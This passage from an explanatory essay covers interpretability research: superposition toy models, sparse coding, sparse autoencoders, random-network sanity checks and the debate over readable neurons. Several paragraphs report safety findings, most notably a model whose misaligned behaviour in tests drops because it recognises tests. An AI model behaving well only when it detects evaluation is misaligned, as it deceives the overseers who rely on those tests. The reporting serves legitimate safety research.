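The network could use the unit for x₁ and ignore x₂. Or it could store both features with opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂

recovered x₁ = ReLU(h), recovered x₂ = ReLU(−h)

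ReLU is a simple rule used in many networks. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | Unit h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Packing causes errors only when both features are active. Each recovered value is then wrong by the smaller of the two features. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

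average error from packing = p² × (1/6 + 1/6) = p²/3

A network that ignores x₂ makes an error whenever x₂ is active. The square of a random value between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so

average error from dropping x₂ = p/3

At p = 0.1, packing gives a loss of 0.0033, while dropping x₂ gives a loss of 0.0333. The loss from dropping is ten times as large because, in 100 typical inputs, x₂ is active about ten times but both features are active together only about once.

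Packing is therefore efficient if units are scarce and features are rare, but it makes the unit harder to interpret. A value of 0.3 might mean that x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is absent, or that x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5.

This result depends on several assumptions. Without the ReLU, the network would output −0.8 for x₂ when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, and the loss from packing would be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has units. The features must also be zero or positive, because the network uses the sign of h to tell them apart.

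The error also depends on how often the features occur together. If both are active with probability q, the expected error from packing them is q/3. Packing causes no error if they never occur together, but it has no benefit if they always do.

The formulas also leave out the *bias*, a constant that a network can add before the ReLU. With a bias, a network that drops x₂ can always output the average value of x₂, p/2, which reduces its error to p/3 − p²/4. Packing without a bias then gives a lower error than dropping x₂ only if p is below 4/7.

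Finally, the two features may not matter equally. If errors on x₂ count a tenth as much as errors on x₁, packing beats dropping x₂ only when p is below about 0.18.

### Pentagons and tetrahedra

The general model has n features and m units, with m smaller than n:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, Wx is the activity of the units, and Wᵀ (the same weights with rows and columns swapped) turns that activity back into n numbers. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and b is the list of biases. Training minimises the average of

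L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues trained one such network to store five features of different importance in two units. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. In a larger model with 20 features and five units, the less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, like x₁ and x₂ above.

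The arrangements were surprisingly regular. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature has a value of 1 and the others are absent, the two far corners receive about −0.81, which the ReLU removes. The two neighbouring corners receive about 0.31, which a negative bias can reduce or remove.

In a network with 400 features and 30 units, the features formed small groups that did not interfere with each other. Some groups had three features in two dimensions (a triangle), and others had four in three dimensions (a tetrahedron) or eight in three dimensions (a square antiprism). Many of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the physics problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other. The network has a similar task because it has to keep the features from interfering.

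Networks switched between arrangements abruptly. When the experimenters made one of the pentagon's features rarer, the other four moved towards it. At a certain point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the fifth feature.

Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably due in part to their toy model. A real network's features differ in importance and frequency, and many occur together. The network also has to compute with them, not just reproduce them. The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it doesn't measure how much superposition a language model contains. It is still useful for testing tools because researchers know the correct answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses it to test a method that splits a network's weights, instead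 of its activity, into parts.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

A layer with more features than units must have at least one polysemantic unit, because every feature has to affect some unit. But polysemantic units can also occur without superposition, as in the tilted code for dogs and fields.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another example. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together. Each one determines the next word. A single unit, which is either on or off, has to help predict that word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct word.

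If the unit responds only to A, the network can identify the word a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit, even though the unit never has to represent two features at once.

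Bricken and colleagues had hoped to make language models readable by preventing superposition, and even trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the units were still polysemantic. Finding polysemantic units is therefore weak evidence of superposition. At least one critic argued in 2026 that the field had misdiagnosed superposition.

### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

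If a network has packed its features, a researcher has to work out their directions from the activity alone. Neuroscientists studied a similar problem in the 1990s. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a system would develop such cells if it described natural scenes sparsely, using only a few active cells for each image.

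They described a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ in amounts aᵢ. A computer looked for the patterns and amounts that minimised

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term adds up the squared errors over all the pixels. The second penalizes spreading activity over many patterns; λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. One version of the penalty was S(a) = log(1 + a²). If σ is 1, two patterns with amounts of 1 each have a total penalty of 1.39. A single pattern with an amount of 1.41 has the same total squared activity but a penalty of 1.10.

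Olshausen and Field used patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American Northwest. They started with 192 random patterns. For each patch, the computer found the best amount of each pattern to use, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the total penalty. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns looked like short pieces of edge at different positions, angles and scales. Principal components analysis, a standard method that has no penalty for spreading activity, produced patterns that covered the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like the patterns the cells respond to.

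The match with real cells was good but not exact. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice for simple cells. The method also did not explain why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction, or how cells at later stages of vision respond. The results showed that sparse coding is enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells, though these properties might have developed in the cortex for some other reason.

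A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Unpacking superposition requires such a code.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activity. It is a second network, which rewrites the activity x of the first as a longer list f of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

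f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Researchers train it to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity x̂, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so that most of them are zero for any given input. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.

In general, nobody can recover thousands of feature values from the activity of a few hundred units. Recovery becomes possible if nearly all the values are zero, because few combinations that sparse could produce the observed activity.

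Given many values of h from the single unit described earlier, an autoencoder with two features would learn one that is active when h is positive, corresponding to x₁, and another that is active when h is negative, corresponding to x₂. But when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the feature for x₁ would be weakly active and the feature for x₂ would be inactive.

The autoencoder would also find two features if the unit carried only one, such as a temperature that can be above or below normal. The network may treat this as a single quantity, even though "hotter than normal" and "colder than normal" are both clear descriptions. The features an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on how it is built.

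Bricken and colleagues used the method on a small language model in 2023. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer of 512 units. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the units' activity. These produced lists of between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one list of 4,096 in detail. They argued that a typical feature in that list was much easier to interpret than a typical unit.

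They chose a simple autoencoder partly to keep the explanation faithful to the model. An autoencoder is about as powerful as a layer of the model, whereas a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model's later layers cannot use.

Early work with sparse autoencoders on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and by 2025 researchers had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offered autoencoders for open model families including Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. By then, however, many researchers doubted that models actually use the features autoencoders find.

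### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Researchers can test a method by applying it to something that can't contain what the method is supposed to find. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active points inside the salmon's brain cavity.

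The scanner divides its field of view into about 130,000 points. If an analysis tests each point separately and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, noise alone should produce about 130 false alarms. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the activity disappeared. Every major software package already offered such corrections, but 67 of 260 relevant articles published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

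*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures in research on networks. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In one demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT. Some directions in its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on the activity did better than guessing.

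Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's result would remain. A random network scrambles its input in a consistent way, so its activity still depends on which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn that some of those words are common in bad reviews. The information is in the activity even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised copy of itself, as well as with chance.

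Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on real language models with ones trained on randomised versions of the same models. The models came from the Pythia family and ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, a separate language model was given text where the feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict which pieces of marked text activated the feature.

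In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the scoring could detect a complete lack of structure, but it couldn't distinguish structure in the text from structure the model had learned.

Trained and random models did differ on another measure. Heap and colleagues checked whether each feature responded to a single token (a word or piece of a word) or to many. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. In the random models, features in every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on the word *serendipitous* is interpretable, but a network can have such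 a feature without learning anything.

Model size also affects how well these scores separate trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a separation in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues found a gap in their smallest models too, but it narrowed as the models grew. They also suggest that an autoencoder's description of a random network may be correct, because such a network carries forward the sparse structure of its input.

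### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised part of the autoencoder. They first tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Each sample had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of which were common ones.

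The fourth design, TopK, allows only a fixed number of active features for each sample. It found 43% of the features in this version and 99.9% in an easier one where all features were equally common, so the easier data must have contained enough information to identify them. The other three designs found almost none of the features in the easier version, yet still rebuilt the activity fairly well. This is possible because, with 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, many wrong combinations come close to the right total.

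The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models. In some, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In others, they fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active, or let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders performed almost as well as normal ones.

| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
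|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted autoencoders were not entirely random, because their unrestricted parts still learned. Even the directions whose movement was limited could turn by up to 37 degrees, since they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough to give a direction a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction the training might favour.

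Still, if training the whole autoencoder barely improves a score, a high score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's features, so researchers need other evidence, such as success at a task that matters for some other reason. But neither set of experiments shows that the features found in trained models are meaningless.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of that kind. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a language model, including those that used a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get around the model's safety training. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on new types of jailbreak, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

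The results were the opposite. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activity was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

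The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. It did worse than the probe trained on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. In that case, the autoencoder might be working correctly, and the probe might be combining many features.

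Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report similar findings on other tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first looked promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but the improvements kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

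After seeing its results, DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had also given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first. According to the post, the team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and learned less than it could have, because it measured how accurately they reconstructed network activity rather than how useful they were.

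The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to 0% with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did not work better than this simple method.

One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so judging research by its immediate usefulness may discourage the most important discoveries. The team accepts that this might be true and says that some researchers should keep pursuing open-ended work, but argues that too many already do, because they enjoy it.

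### What autoencoders are still good for

Critics and defenders disagree less than these results might suggest. Smith and colleagues used autoencoders to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before running the comparison, and the correction may have helped the linear probes. The December post calls autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning they can find things nobody was looking for. Its examples include a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

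A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose what it should detect and collect examples of it. Autoencoders did worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent, which is therefore strong evidence against using them as detectors but weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) defends them on similar grounds, calling them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Anthropic's researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look at which features were active. They can then use those features to monitor other conversations.

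Researchers admit that interpreting a model's features is laborious, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, and many features concern grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the model's activity over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features in an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the most active feature in the autoencoder trained on averaged activity concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

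A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77% of the time. But it picked the right message out of ten only 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, which often record specific words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also introduces a method that turns a model's activity directly into text. The company says it learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and related tools, but that trained researchers still have to interpret the tools' output.

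### Weights that only interfere

Even a perfect list of features would not be enough to explain a network, because we would also need to know how the features affect each other. Superposition makes this hard too. In the case of two features in one unit, the weights from features to outputs are

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 1 | −1 |
| From x₂ | −1 | 1 |

The weights of −1 exist only because the features share a unit. The ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is active, but they cause the error when both are. Because they are as large as the useful weights, someone reading the table might wrongly conclude that each feature is there to suppress the other.

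In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such *interference weights* in a one-layer language model trained on ordinary text and code. The model had 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its parts passed information through a shared list of just 256 numbers. They replaced the layer's polysemantic units with 4,096 more readable features and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part. This gave about 331 million *virtual weights*, over 100 times the number of actual parameters.

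For example, the model reads the word ACETYLCHOLINE in pieces and correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token makes "utions" more likely, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so removing it during training would have done little to improve predictions.

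Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing each one makes the predictions better or worse. The size of a weight was a poor guide to either. The largest weights were useful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script.

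Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Nearly all the weights with the greatest effect were helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

The researchers had hoped that removing interference would leave a model small enough to read. But nearly half of the weights in their sample helped on average, which suggests that tens of millions of useful weights would remain. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or some 8 million, which is still more than the number of parameters in the original model.

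Turner, Wu and Batson suspect the problem is how they described the model. They treated each token separately, but the model may work with groups of tokens, such as those that share a language or part of speech. A single weight between two groups could then replace thousands of weights between individual tokens.

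## Whether single units and cells have nameable jobs

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow argued that neuroscientists should explain perception in terms of single cells. He proposed that cells further from the sense organs respond to more specific things, and that fewer of them are active at once. A small group of these cells would together represent a perceived scene, with each cell standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

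If Barlow was right, researchers could explain at least part of a brain by labelling its cells one at a time. This probably won't work everywhere, since the prefrontal cells that Rigotti and colleagues recorded typically responded in many different conditions. Interpretability researchers disagree in a similar way about the units of language models, and their debate intensified again in late 2026.

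### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known evidence for Barlow's view comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes in their medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where seizures start, and the same electrodes can record single cells. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a cell in one patient that fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but hardly at all for pictures of other people, animals or buildings. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her printed name. A photograph and a printed name look nothing alike, so "Halle Berry" is a better label for the cell than any description of a shape.

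Each patient first saw about 90 pictures. The team noted which ones excited a cell, then later showed the patient several different pictures of the same people and things. They recorded from 993 cells or small clusters of cells in eight patients. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to a particular person, place or thing across different pictures.

But 90 pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognise. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quiroga, estimated from such recordings that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of things. For someone who can recognise 10,000 people, places and objects, that is 50 things. A random set of 90 would contain none of a cell's 50 things about 64% of the time, exactly one 29% of the time, and more than one 7% of the time. So about four in five of the cells that responded at all would seem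 to respond to a single thing.

The label "Jennifer Aniston cell" turned out to be too narrow, because the next day the cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who acted in the same television series. But recordings can also understate how selective cells are, because electrodes tend to miss cells that almost never fire, and those may be the most selective ones. Nobody silenced these cells, so the recordings can't show whether a patient needs them to recognise anyone.

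According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), theorists have generally assumed that giving a concept its own cell is inefficient and fragile, which makes such cells surprising. The paper proves that in the best code each cell represents a single variable, under assumptions including that activity can't be negative and uses energy. Whittington and colleagues reached a similar result for brains. It is less clear whether the proof covers language models, because ordinary training doesn't penalise activity, and units in many recent models can have strongly negative activity.

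### Cammarata's case for readable units

The dispute about language models mainly concerns MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain most of the units in a transformer. These alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Both kinds of layer add their results to a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input.

Researchers lost some advantages of reading MLP units directly when they turned to sparse autoencoders. As *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out, reading units directly requires no second trained model, and researchers can remove the units they have named to test what those units do. They can also repeat the reading on another version of the model and compare the results. The paper takes no side on whether units or learned features are better. It explains that researchers switched because one unit can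 mix several meanings and nobody had set a threshold for which units belong on a list.

The evidence that single units mix several jobs had seemed strong. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person score the units of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median unit scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI that same year found about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable by its loosest measure.

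Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He offers this as a working hypothesis and begins with the examples that first persuaded people.

The most famous example was a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. This can be tested by checking whether the unit also responds to V shapes in other objects. The explanation would also have to account for cat legs, which *Zoom In* listed as a third thing the unit responds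 to.

The other example was a circuit in InceptionV1. The network has a clear car detector, whose output seemed to spread in the next layer into a set of units that mainly detect dogs. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog units from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and that the connections reflect ordinary generalisation. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

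This applies the faithfulness test from the two-unit example at the start to a real network. If Cammarata is right about the connections, the circuit is no longer evidence for superposition, though superposition could still occur elsewhere.

### Retrained networks and growing units

Cammarata also trained new versions of the image classifier InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames faults in the architecture and weak tools that made the problem look worse. Later designers fixed those faults because they made deep layers learn badly. With those ordinary improvements, and the same network size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

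He repeated this for networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of units caused unrelated features to share a unit, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret. They were still mostly interpretable, but their units represented broader categories. For example, a small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for particular kinds.

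The basic toy models of Elhage and colleagues could not have shown this pattern, because their features were independent and there were no similar ones to merge. Real categories overlap, so a network short of units can use fewer by treating a van and a saloon alike, with little loss if both predict similar answers. The weakness of the retraining result is that "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement, but he has put the network online, so readers can inspect the units themselves.

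For units that still seem to do several things, he proposes *recursive generalization*. A unit starts with one job, expands to related ones, then expands from those in turn. One unit in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call its triggers unrelated. Cammarata followed the least readable units he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and says they too had expanded to related jobs. The cell that fired for two actresses from one series would also fit this pattern.

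His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A unit in this kind of model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs often have different jobs, so he counts them separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

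He warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on how weak an activation the auditor ignores and on what counts as one job. A unit for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool had labeled it "unrelated jobs". On closer inspection, the unit was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

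The scores from 2023 may still be right. The median of 0 came from a one-layer model with 512 units, while Qwen3-32B is thousands of times larger and was trained differently. Small models may have messier units, and the rater in 2023 had much poorer tools.

### What the critics dispute

Several researchers told MIT Technology Review, or wrote elsewhere, that the essay claims too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have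 taken his claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic's researchers published two months before the essay, starts from the opposite premise, that each unit contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A unit has a label if a short description fits it when it is strongly active. Calling the label complete is a stronger claim, because the description must then cover everything the unit does that affects the model's output. Saying that labels explain behaviour is stronger still, because someone who knew the labels and the connections must then be able to work out what the model will do and why. Cammarata's audit is evidence that units have labels. Hilton's figure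 is about how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain, which could be almost none even if every unit had a correct label.

### How complete the labels are

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, appeared three weeks later and tested how well labels describe units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the units of a layer into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

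To find out which activity matters, they first kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 units in each token's chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Weak activity therefore contributes little in total, so a label that fits only a unit's strong activity may cover most of what the unit contributes.

Tigges and colleagues next looked for each unit's *modes*. They traced which earlier units had driven a unit and which later parts of the model had used its output, then grouped similar cases. Most units had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But they write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". One unit responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado".

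AI agents ran experiments on the units and wrote a description of each one. A judge model used these descriptions to distinguish passages in which a unit fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.

A label can score high on this measure and still be incomplete. For example, a hypothetical unit labeled "Colorado" might fire strongly for Colorado in 90% of cases and for tornadoes in 10%. If half the test passages make the unit fire strongly and half are random text that mentions neither, a judge who knows only the label gets 90% of the first half and all of the second half right. The average is 95%, even though the label misses one in ten of the unit's strong activations.

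Tigges and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, they switched units off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back the activity that the judge predicted from the descriptions. In the range where units are strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the second, a model used the descriptions to write new text that made units fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict new behaviour, as the definition of interpretable requires, though the unrepaired 27% shows that they are incomplete.

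A label that describes only when a unit fires can also leave out what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to the residual stream. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. These subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the unit fires doesn't mention John.

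Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit could still add one concept in one context and a different concept in another. The context would show which concept applied, so such a unit would be much easier to read than the earlier one that packed x₁ and x₂ together, where an activity of 0.3 could mean two different things.

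All these tests used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the techniques do.

### From units to behaviour

To explain a behaviour, researchers need to find the units that produce it as well as label them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb must be "does" because the subject is "athlete", not "managers". They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and ranked the model's units by how much they affected the choice of verb.

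They then kept the highest-ranking units active and fixed all the others at their average values. If m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the incorrect one, the score is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with every unit fixed) / (m of the whole model − m with every unit fixed)

For example, suppose the whole model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, a model with every unit fixed scores them equally, and the circuit alone scores the right verb 4.5 points higher. Faithfulness is then 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and leaves the other units active. It should be close to zero, because a high value would mean the other units can do the task without the circuit.

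About 100 units were enough to control the choice of verb, and with a better way of ranking them, about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second trained model, were no smaller. Using the autoencoder also made the explanation less accurate for this task, because nobody can label its error term, the part of the activity that it fails to rebuild.

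*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) shows that a few hundred units don't explain every prediction, despite what the grammar result might suggest. The study measured how many units per token each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the rise in Goodfire's experiment. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number, because they had so many more units in total.

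| Family | Sizes compared | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of units grew 36-fold. Reading the labels of the 286,000 units behind a single token would take more than three days at one label per second.

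The grammar circuit is so much smaller mainly because Arora and colleagues measured only the preference between two forms of one verb, so units that affected both forms equally didn't count. The study of 23 models counted everything needed to keep the entire prediction nearly unchanged, including the many units that each have a slight effect. Researchers may be able to read an explanation of why a model wrote "does" and not "do", but a full account of the same token is still far too long to read.

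inneratom-ai also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Goodfire left one expert that is always active out of the count. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, although ranking all the units together brings the number needed down to 12%. The router may also make units look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens about law, say, then every unit in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two other models, sorting the tokens with a standard grouping method in place of the router made units look almost as selective. Nobody has yet repeated the check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Nor does the study test the 90% figure, for which its author plans a separate labelling experiment.

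### Units that work in groups

Some jobs belong to a group of units rather than to any single unit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. For each of ten million pieces of text, they found the five units in each layer that most influenced the next word. They linked units that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a computer to divide the resulting network of links into communities.

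One community of six units, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after the word "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Removing the six units changes the top prediction to "crucial".

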